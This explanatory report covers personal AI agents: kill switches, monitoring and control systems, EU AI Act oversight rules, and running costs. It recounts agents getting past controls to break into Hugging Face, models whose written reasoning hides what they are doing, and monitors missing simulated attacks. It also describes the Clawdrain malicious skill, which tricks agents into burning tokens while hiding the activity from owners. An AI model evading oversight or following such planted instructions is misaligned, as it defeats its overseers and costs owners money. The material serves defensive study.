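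Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. Suppose the agent has just paid the print lab, and the harness halts it before it can add the payment to the spreadsheet. When the agent restarts, the invoice looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. OpenClaw tries to avoid this by not simply repeating an interrupted command. Helpers that resume after a restart first check the result of any action whose outcome is uncertain. But if the bank takes a day to show the payment, the agent may not find it. She should compare the spreadsheet with her bank statement before letting the agent pay anything again.

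### What the products offer

Perplexity has promoted its kill switch heavily. The Next Web says the switch gives users immediate control of Personal Computer, and Cult of Mac says it can shut the system down immediately. Neither explains what "the system" includes. Because the processing happens on Perplexity's servers, a switch that closed only the program on the Mac would cut the agent off from local files but could leave a cloud task working in Gmail. Perplexity has presumably thought of this, but buyers paying $200 a month should be told exactly what the switch stops.

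| Agent | Ways to stop it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Computer | A kill switch | Whether it ends cloud tasks, schedules and access to connected accounts |
| Gemini Spark | The owner has to turn Spark on, so can presumably turn it off | What that does to a task in progress |
| Muse | Meta could shut down the owner's virtual machine | Whether the owner can, and what happens to scheduled work |
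| Dots | OpenAI's monitoring can pause or stop a Dot; the owner can watch its computer and send it messages | Whether the owner has a halt that bypasses the model, and whether it closes signed-in websites |
| OpenClaw | Stop phrases, /stop, stopping the gateway, shutting down the computer | Whether /stop has any effect on timers |

OpenAI's monitoring can halt a Dot without the Dot's cooperation. But Riley describes it as a response to safety concerns, and a Dot that is sending the wrong contract to the wrong client may not raise one. An owner who spots the mistake can tell the Dot to change course, but that depends on the model following the instruction, which is what Yue was relying on.

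Google and Meta don't seem to have published what stopping Spark or Muse does at each layer. Meta's design would make a thorough stop fairly easy, because each owner's agent has its own virtual machine, and shutting that down would end the run, the helpers and the background programs together.

OpenClaw looks best in this comparison partly because its documentation is detailed, which is also where most of the gaps described above appear. A commercial agent may stop more thoroughly than OpenClaw without anybody outside the company knowing. Owners can test some of this themselves. The photographer could copy 200 files into a test folder, tell the agent to rename them one at a time, trigger the stop from her phone, and count how many more files it renames. She could then wait an hour to see whether anything starts again.

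Poor documentation was already common before most of these products existed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 agents. It found no documented way to stop Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or the automations that customers build with n8n, although all of these can act on their own. On some company platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which gives customers a strong reason to delay stopping a single agent. Twelve of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a limit.

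The index records what makers disclose, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the control is missing. But an owner who can't find a stop button in the documentation probably won't find it in an emergency.

### Kill switches for companies

A company with hundreds of agents can't rely on employees to notice when an agent goes wrong. MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce that connects companies' software, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. The agents send their requests to a model through a server called a model proxy. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two sets of rules on that server. One detects signs of trouble, such as leaks of personal data, prompt injection or attempts to gain more access. The other blocks a particular agent from using the proxy.

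When the software flags an agent, an administrator must review its history before quarantining it. A quarantined agent gets no more answers from the model, so it can't choose another action. Administrators can undo a mistaken quarantine in seconds, which makes them much less reluctant to use it than to revoke credentials.

Both sets of rules identify the agent from its login token, and a company has to set them up beforehand to read the same part of the token. Otherwise, the administrator may block a different identity from the one the software flagged. The company also has to apply the rules to every proxy it wants to protect. The feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves.

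Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. It quotes the vendor's assurance that the order to halt holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". MuleSoft's documentation describes only blocking access to models, which would not by itself end a program the agent had already started or cancel a token for an outside service. The two descriptions may refer to different versions.

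### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents got past their intended controls in summer 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new rule is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors check models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. If it looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

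This arrangement is useful because it pauses the agent when nobody is sure what to do, whereas under most arrangements an agent continues until someone decides to stop it. However, an agent can do a lot before the pause. One that acts every two seconds takes 900 actions in 30 minutes, and 1,800 if the alert and the decision each take the full time allowed. According to Axios, OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and an hour is quick against an attack that slow. It would be far too slow against a bulk deletion like Yue's. OpenAI's stated goal is to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

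All of this depends on the monitor noticing a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what it is doing. OpenAI's monitors also examine the model's actions and internal activity, which should help. But detection can be uneven. Axios reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

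OpenAI can now stop a job much faster once someone has decided to do so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision, enough time for about 17 actions at the same pace. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks a research job's permission each time the job requests more output, and refuses the request if the job has been stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

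If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs get no output until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. Personal agents, by contrast, mostly keep running when they lose contact with their owner's phone. A maker could require the agent to renew its permission every few minutes from a service that the owner can switch off, but then a fault in that service would stop everybody's agents.

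The 30-minute rule and Control Room both cover OpenAI's research, and neither is a promise to ChatGPT customers. OpenAI wrote the rule before it released Dots, and the rule doesn't mention them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate emergency controls for its public services.

### Logs and stop buttons in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires activity logs and a way to stop the system, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. That is far longer than the 24 hours of app history that Google has promised for assistants on Android.

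Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The system must then come to a halt "in a safe state", so stopping quickly is not enough. An agent that stops between paying a bill and recording it has halted, but arguably not safely. Providers must also make overseers aware that people tend to trust automated output too much, a tendency that the studies of approval prompts measured.

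These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU institutions agreed in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. So no maker of a personal agent has to meet Article 12 or 14 yet.

Most won't have to afterwards either. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The list doesn't include managing an inbox or paying small bills, so an agent can do a good deal of damage with someone's mail and money without legally being high-risk.

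The same agent could come under the rules if someone gave it a different job. Suppose the photographer advertises for an assistant and has the agent rank the applicants. Recruitment is on the list. If the maker didn't intend the agent for recruitment, the photographer may count as the provider under the Act because she changed its purpose, and she would then be responsible for the logging and the stop button. The Act exempts purely personal use from the duties of users, but the exemption wouldn't apply because she would be hiring for her business.

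## What an always-on agent costs in computing, money and energy

Even an agent that makes no mistakes costs money to run, and much of that money goes to reprocessing text the model has already read.

### Why agents use so many tokens

At every step, the harness sends the model the instructions, the relevant memory and the whole run so far, and the provider counts all of it as input again. A chatbot works the same way, but it usually sends the model less text and makes one call per question.

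Suppose every job starts with 30,000 tokens of text and each tool call adds another 1,000. The photographer's agent needs five tool calls to file and pay an invoice, so the harness calls the model six times, including once for the closing message. If a job starts with S tokens, grows by d at each step and takes n calls, the total input is

nS + d × n(n − 1)/2.

For the invoice, this gives

6 × 30,000 + 1,000 × 15 = 195,000 tokens.

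The six-call invoice job uses 195,000 tokens, of which only 35,000 are new. The other 160,000 are text that the model has already processed in the same run. Longer jobs use more tokens per call because each call reprocesses the text added by earlier calls, and the total for this reprocessing grows with the square of the number of calls. A 60-call job uses 3.57 million tokens, about 18 times as many as the invoice job, for ten times the calls.

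The 30,000 figure is a reasonable assumption. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) found that a normal request to OpenClaw used between 13,337 and 60,593 input tokens in total, depending on the model. They also report that every call includes the instructions for every enabled skill, even those the agent never uses, so an owner can save a little by removing skills she doesn't need.

Most other measurements come from programming. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted the tokens in eight weeks of his work with Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of which were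 text the model had already read.

| Work | Tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chat exchange | About 1,000 | Skeptical Science |
| Normal request to OpenClaw | 13,000 to 61,000 (input only) | Dong and Lu |
| Another programmer's median Claude Code session | 592,000 | Skeptical Science |
| Hausfather's average prompt to Claude Code | Nearly 3 million | Skeptical Science |
| Hausfather's median Claude Code session | About 10 million | Skeptical Science |

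Handling an invoice is a much smaller job than a programming session, so the OpenClaw row is probably the best guide to an inbox agent. An always-on agent is expensive because it runs so often.

An agent's owner pays for tokens whether or not the task succeeds, and using more of them doesn't reliably improve the result. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a moderate cost, and that in the most expensive runs agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems none of them solved than on those they all solved, probably because they are bad at detecting when to stop.

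### The price of waking up

At OpenClaw's default of one heartbeat every 30 minutes, an agent that reads 30,000 input tokens each time uses

48 × 30,000 = 1.44 million tokens a day,

or 43.2 million in 30 days, before it has done any work. The costs that Dong and Lu calculated imply list prices in July 2026 of $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A month of checks would therefore cost

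43.2 × $3 = $129.60

with the first model and

43.2 × $0.14 = $6.05

with the second. The few tokens in each "nothing to report" reply add almost nothing.

Providers charge less for text they have cached. They store the results of processing a piece of text and reuse them if the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal input price for text it reads from the cache. If 27,000 of the 30,000 tokens in each check came from the cache, a month of checks with Sonnet would cost $24.62 instead of $129.60.

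The heartbeat may not get that discount, though, because caches expire. Anthropic's charge for writing to a cache depends on how long it lasts, and Bai and colleagues used the rate for a five-minute cache, which expires long before the next check. Caching works much better within a job, where the calls are only seconds apart. It would cut the input cost of the photographer's invoice from about 59 cents to 15, leaving aside the charge for writing to the cache.

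Running 20 such jobs a day would cost about $92 a month with caching, while checking for new work without caching would cost more, at $130 a month.

Owners can avoid much of this by changing the settings. OpenClaw can limit heartbeats to certain hours, start each one without the earlier conversation, and send the model only the checklist instead of all the usual workspace files. If the photographer limited heartbeats to between 8 a.m. and midnight and cut each one to 5,000 tokens, she would use 160,000 tokens a day instead of 1.44 million. OpenClaw also lengthens the default interval between heartbeats to an hour for some Anthropic logins.

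### What owners pay

Most owners of commercial agents pay for a subscription instead of tokens. When Perplexity announced Personal Computer in March, it offered the $200 Max plan with 10,000 credits a month, but Cult of Mac noted that the company hadn't published how many credits each kind of task would use.

Perplexity's help page now lists a price of $1 per 100 credits, so the monthly allowance of 10,000 credits is worth $100. Max subscribers may also get a one-time bonus of 35,000 credits, which lasts for a limited time. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan get a one-time bonus of 4,000 but no monthly credits for Computer, the cloud agent. The page gives two different ranges for a light task, 15 to 70 credits in its summary and 100 to 350 in its table. The largest projects use up to 9,800 credits, nearly the whole monthly allowance.

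The difference matters to someone with many small jobs. At 15 credits each, the photographer's 600 jobs a month would use 9,000 credits and fit within the plan. At 100 credits each, they would use 60,000, and she would have to buy another $500 worth. She should run a few invoices and check the usage figure for each before letting the agent handle them all.

The hardware is a smaller expense. Apple launched the M4 Mac mini at $599 in 2024, the price of three months of the Max plan. In its promotions, Perplexity suggests a machine with as much memory as possible, which costs far more. Most owners probably don't need the extra memory, since Perplexity's servers run the models.

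Dots used to require a $100 plan and now come with the $20 one, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta don't seem to publish fixed task or token allowances for Dots, Spark or Muse, so their prices are hard to compare with Perplexity's.

Limits can also change after people have subscribed. Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, but Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with revenue, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026). TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) describes complaints about cuts to usage limits, including one from a subscriber who had run out four days early. If an always-on agent stopped working for that long, a photographer who no longer checked her own inbox might not notice at first.

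### From tokens to electricity

Published estimates of the energy used by a chatbot answer are now fairly consistent. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 estimates of AI energy use and put a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that a single query uses less energy than many people fear. Bahi's estimate for one task by a programming agent is 150 Wh (range 60 to 290), about 440 times as much as the chat answer. The agent estimate rests entirely on Hausfather's logs.

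To estimate the energy use of an inbox agent, one needs a figure per token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached ones. He based this on work by the research group Epoch AI and on Anthropic's prices, assuming in effect that a token's energy use follows its price. With these figures, a day of uncached checks uses

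1.44 × 390 = 562 Wh.

The photographer's 20 jobs involve 0.7 million new tokens and 3.2 million cached ones, which add

0.7 × 390 + 3.2 × 39 = 398 Wh.

The total is about 960 Wh a day, or nearly one kilowatt-hour (kWh). According to Couch, whose comparison Willison relays, one of his own heavy days of programming uses about as much electricity as 4,400 typical chatbot queries, one dishwasher run or a day of running a refrigerator. At 0.3 Wh per query, this is 1.3 kWh, so the photographer's agent would use roughly three-quarters as much electricity as her fridge. Electricity seems to be a small part of the bill. At 16.8 cents per kWh, a typical US household price, it would cost 16 cents a day, compared with about $7 for the tokens at Sonnet's list price.

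The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. If the cache covered all the checks, the total would fall to about 450 Wh. The total could also be higher. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. Couch's figures, which include 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, give 6.8 Wh for the same prompt, about a fifth as much. If everything used five times as much energy as he assumed, the agent would use 4.8 kWh a day, more than three fridges use.

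These totals leave out the agent's output, the training of the model, the manufacture of the chips, spare servers kept for busy periods, and the cloud computer or Mac mini that the agent runs on.

The largest uncertainty is how much energy it takes to reread cached text. No provider discloses this, and Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy for new text. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a run of 153 calls in which the input counted for a single call rose to 164,000 tokens, but the computer typically had to process only about 2,900 new tokens per call. Multiplying an agent's total token count by the energy for new text therefore gives a figure that is much too high.

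The way a provider runs the model also makes a large difference to energy use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured agents on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and found that energy per step generally rose as the context grew. A single agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. An agent reads a lot of text for each word it writes, and the chip sits idle while tools run. A cloud provider can fill those gaps with other customers' requests, but the owner's machine usually has no other requests to run, so running an agent at home may not save any energy, even if it's good for privacy.

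### Total demand

The consulting firm Gartner expects the world's data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 447 in 2025, and attributes 31% of the 2026 total to servers built for AI. These estimates draw on relatively solid information about equipment and buildings, but estimates of how much of that electricity goes to always-on agents are mostly guesswork.

Bahi's rule for scaling up is that a billion people using 24 Wh a day each draw an average of one gigawatt. A billion agents like the photographer's would draw 40 gigawatts, or about 62% of what Gartner's forecast implies for all data centres. If the agents of Grok Bot's 800,000 paying users worked like hers, they would draw only 32 megawatts, or about 0.05% of the data-centre total. Both estimates assume the same energy use per agent, so whether agents look like a crisis for the grid or a trivial load depends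 on how many people own them.

Forecasts also depend on how many tokens each agent uses. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* originally assumed that an agent would use about 140 million tokens to do the work a person does in an eight-hour day. The paper cut that figure to about 10 million after a reader pointed out data on real use. This correction is larger than most technical disagreements about energy per token, and the revised forecast still has a wide range.

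### Loops and Clawdrain

Runaway use can start without an attacker. Suppose the photographer's agent emails a supplier to say thanks for an invoice, and the supplier's agent replies. If new mail triggers both agents and hers handles one message every two minutes, it will run 240 times in eight hours. At 30,000 tokens per run, that is 7.2 million tokens, as many as five days of heartbeats use. The real figure would be higher because each message makes the thread longer.

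An attacker can cause the same waste deliberately. Dong and Lu built a malicious OpenClaw skill called Clawdrain that appears to fetch data, such as news headlines. According to the skill's instructions, the data provider requires verification before it releases anything. The agent must write out every number from 1 to, for example, 1,000 and submit the list to a small program included with the skill. The program then requires the list again for the next stage. If the agent abbreviates the list, the program rejects it and the agent must repeat the stage. After the last stage, the program delivers the data.

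Each exchange stays in the conversation, so the model processes it again on every later call. In the most demanding version, with 2,000 numbers and five stages, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 218,697 input tokens, 16 times the 13,337 for a normal request. DeepSeek V4 Flash sensibly wrote a script to produce the numbers, but still used nearly three times as many tokens as normal because it had to go through all the stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about four times as many tokens as normal in the two milder versions and five times as many in the most demanding one, where it also failed to return the headlines.

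Caching doesn't prevent the attack. Most of the extra input was cached text, which is cheaper but not free, and the attack added a lot of it. Dong and Lu measured the combined effect of the long lists, the extra stages and the retries, so their results don't show how much each adds.

The owner may not notice, because she usually gets the right answer. The skill tells the agent to show friendly progress messages such as "Thinking" in place of the details, and a scheduled run may show nothing at all while it happens. For safety, the researchers did not test scheduled runs, but the possible cost is easy to work out. With Sonnet, the mildest version raised the price of a request from about $0.19 to $0.80 before any discount for caching. If the heartbeat ran the skill at every check, the extra cost over 30 days would be

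1,440 × ($0.7995 − $0.1869) = $882.

An owner with a subscription would lose her allowance instead of money, and her agent would stop doing its real work. The attacker gains nothing directly from either result, so this attack is probably less common than password theft. It could still appeal to someone who wants to disable a rival's agent.

If new mail wakes the agent, an attacker can run up the owner's bill just by sending email. At Sonnet's price, reading one email with 30,000 tokens of context costs about nine cents, so 1,000 emails can cost the photographer $90, while sending them costs almost nothing. The attacker doesn't need a prompt injection or a malicious skill, which usually reaches owners through a marketplace.

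### Spending caps and cut-offs

A spending cap limits the loss whatever the cause, like the limit on the photographer's payment card. Perplexity gives every Max account a monthly cap on extra charges, set at $200 by default and adjustable up to $5,000. When the owner reaches the cap, active tasks pause and Perplexity charges nothing more until she changes the settings. Automatic credit purchases are off by default and have their own monthly limit.

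The credit balance is a looser limit than the cap. According to the help page, tasks pause when credits run out, but a task already running may continue to the end and leave the balance below zero. Perplexity restores credits when a task fails because of an error on its side. It doesn't refund credits used before the owner stops a task, even a runaway one.

A monthly cap also lets a loop use up the whole month's budget in one night. If she could set a daily limit of $7, a loop would cost her at most $7 that day, and the agent could run again the next morning. A limit on each job would be better still, because it would stop the loop without stopping everything else.

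Output caps that are too tight can waste money and energy. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, some agents used up their output allowance before writing anything useful. Doubling the allowance cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen, because many more runs succeeded. Telling the agent how much of its budget remained reduced the number of runs that hit the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, and cut energy per solved task by about 40%.

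Bai and colleagues tested whether agents can estimate the cost of a job before starting it. The models' predictions correlated only weakly with actual use, at 0.39 at best, and were consistently too low. Such an estimate might be good enough to warn an owner that a job looks unusually large, but it isn't reliable enough for setting a budget.

ServiceNow's cut-off for repeated triggers is based on how often a trigger fires on the same records, not on what it costs. By default, a day counts as runaway if a trigger fires five times on each of at least 25 different records, such as support tickets. After one such day the software emails a warning, and after two it sends a stronger one. After three it disables the trigger, but only if an administrator has turned on enforcement; the default setting only sends warnings.

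These thresholds suit a large company, where a badly written rule might process the same dozens of tickets over and over. They would miss the photographer's thank-you loop, since it involves one email thread, however many times it repeats. The software also checks only once a day. Companies can change the thresholds, and a much stricter rule would make sense for a personal agent, such as pausing any thread that wakes the agent more than five times in an hour. Ordinary code can count these wake-ups without using any tokens.

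### Cheaper tasks, and more of them

The makers reply that the cost of each task is falling quickly, and they have good evidence. OpenAI now sends some of the Dots' work to models that need less computing power. Forlini reports that, by the company's figures, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries or booking classes. Google said that the energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

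Owners can save as well. If the photographer replaced the heartbeat with a trigger for new mail and received ten relevant messages a day, her agent would wake 10 times instead of 48, cutting the tokens used for waking by 79%. She would need a simple filter to keep spam from waking it. A cheaper model could do the first sorting, though she should check how well it resists prompt injection, since it would be reading strangers' mail.

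Falling costs also lead people to use agents more. Hausfather points out that AI's total energy use has not fallen, even though AI chips have become about 150 times as energy-efficient since 2016. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. When each task costs a seventh as much, total cost falls only if the number of tasks grows less than sevenfold. OpenAI used its efficiency gains to offer Dots to far more people, at a fifth of the previous subscription price.

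An owner can bring an inbox agent's electricity use well below her fridge's by changing a few settings. For the power grid, the number of agents probably matters more than the efficiency of each one. The companies that know how many agents are running, and how often they wake, haven't published enough to show whether the number or the efficiency is growing faster.
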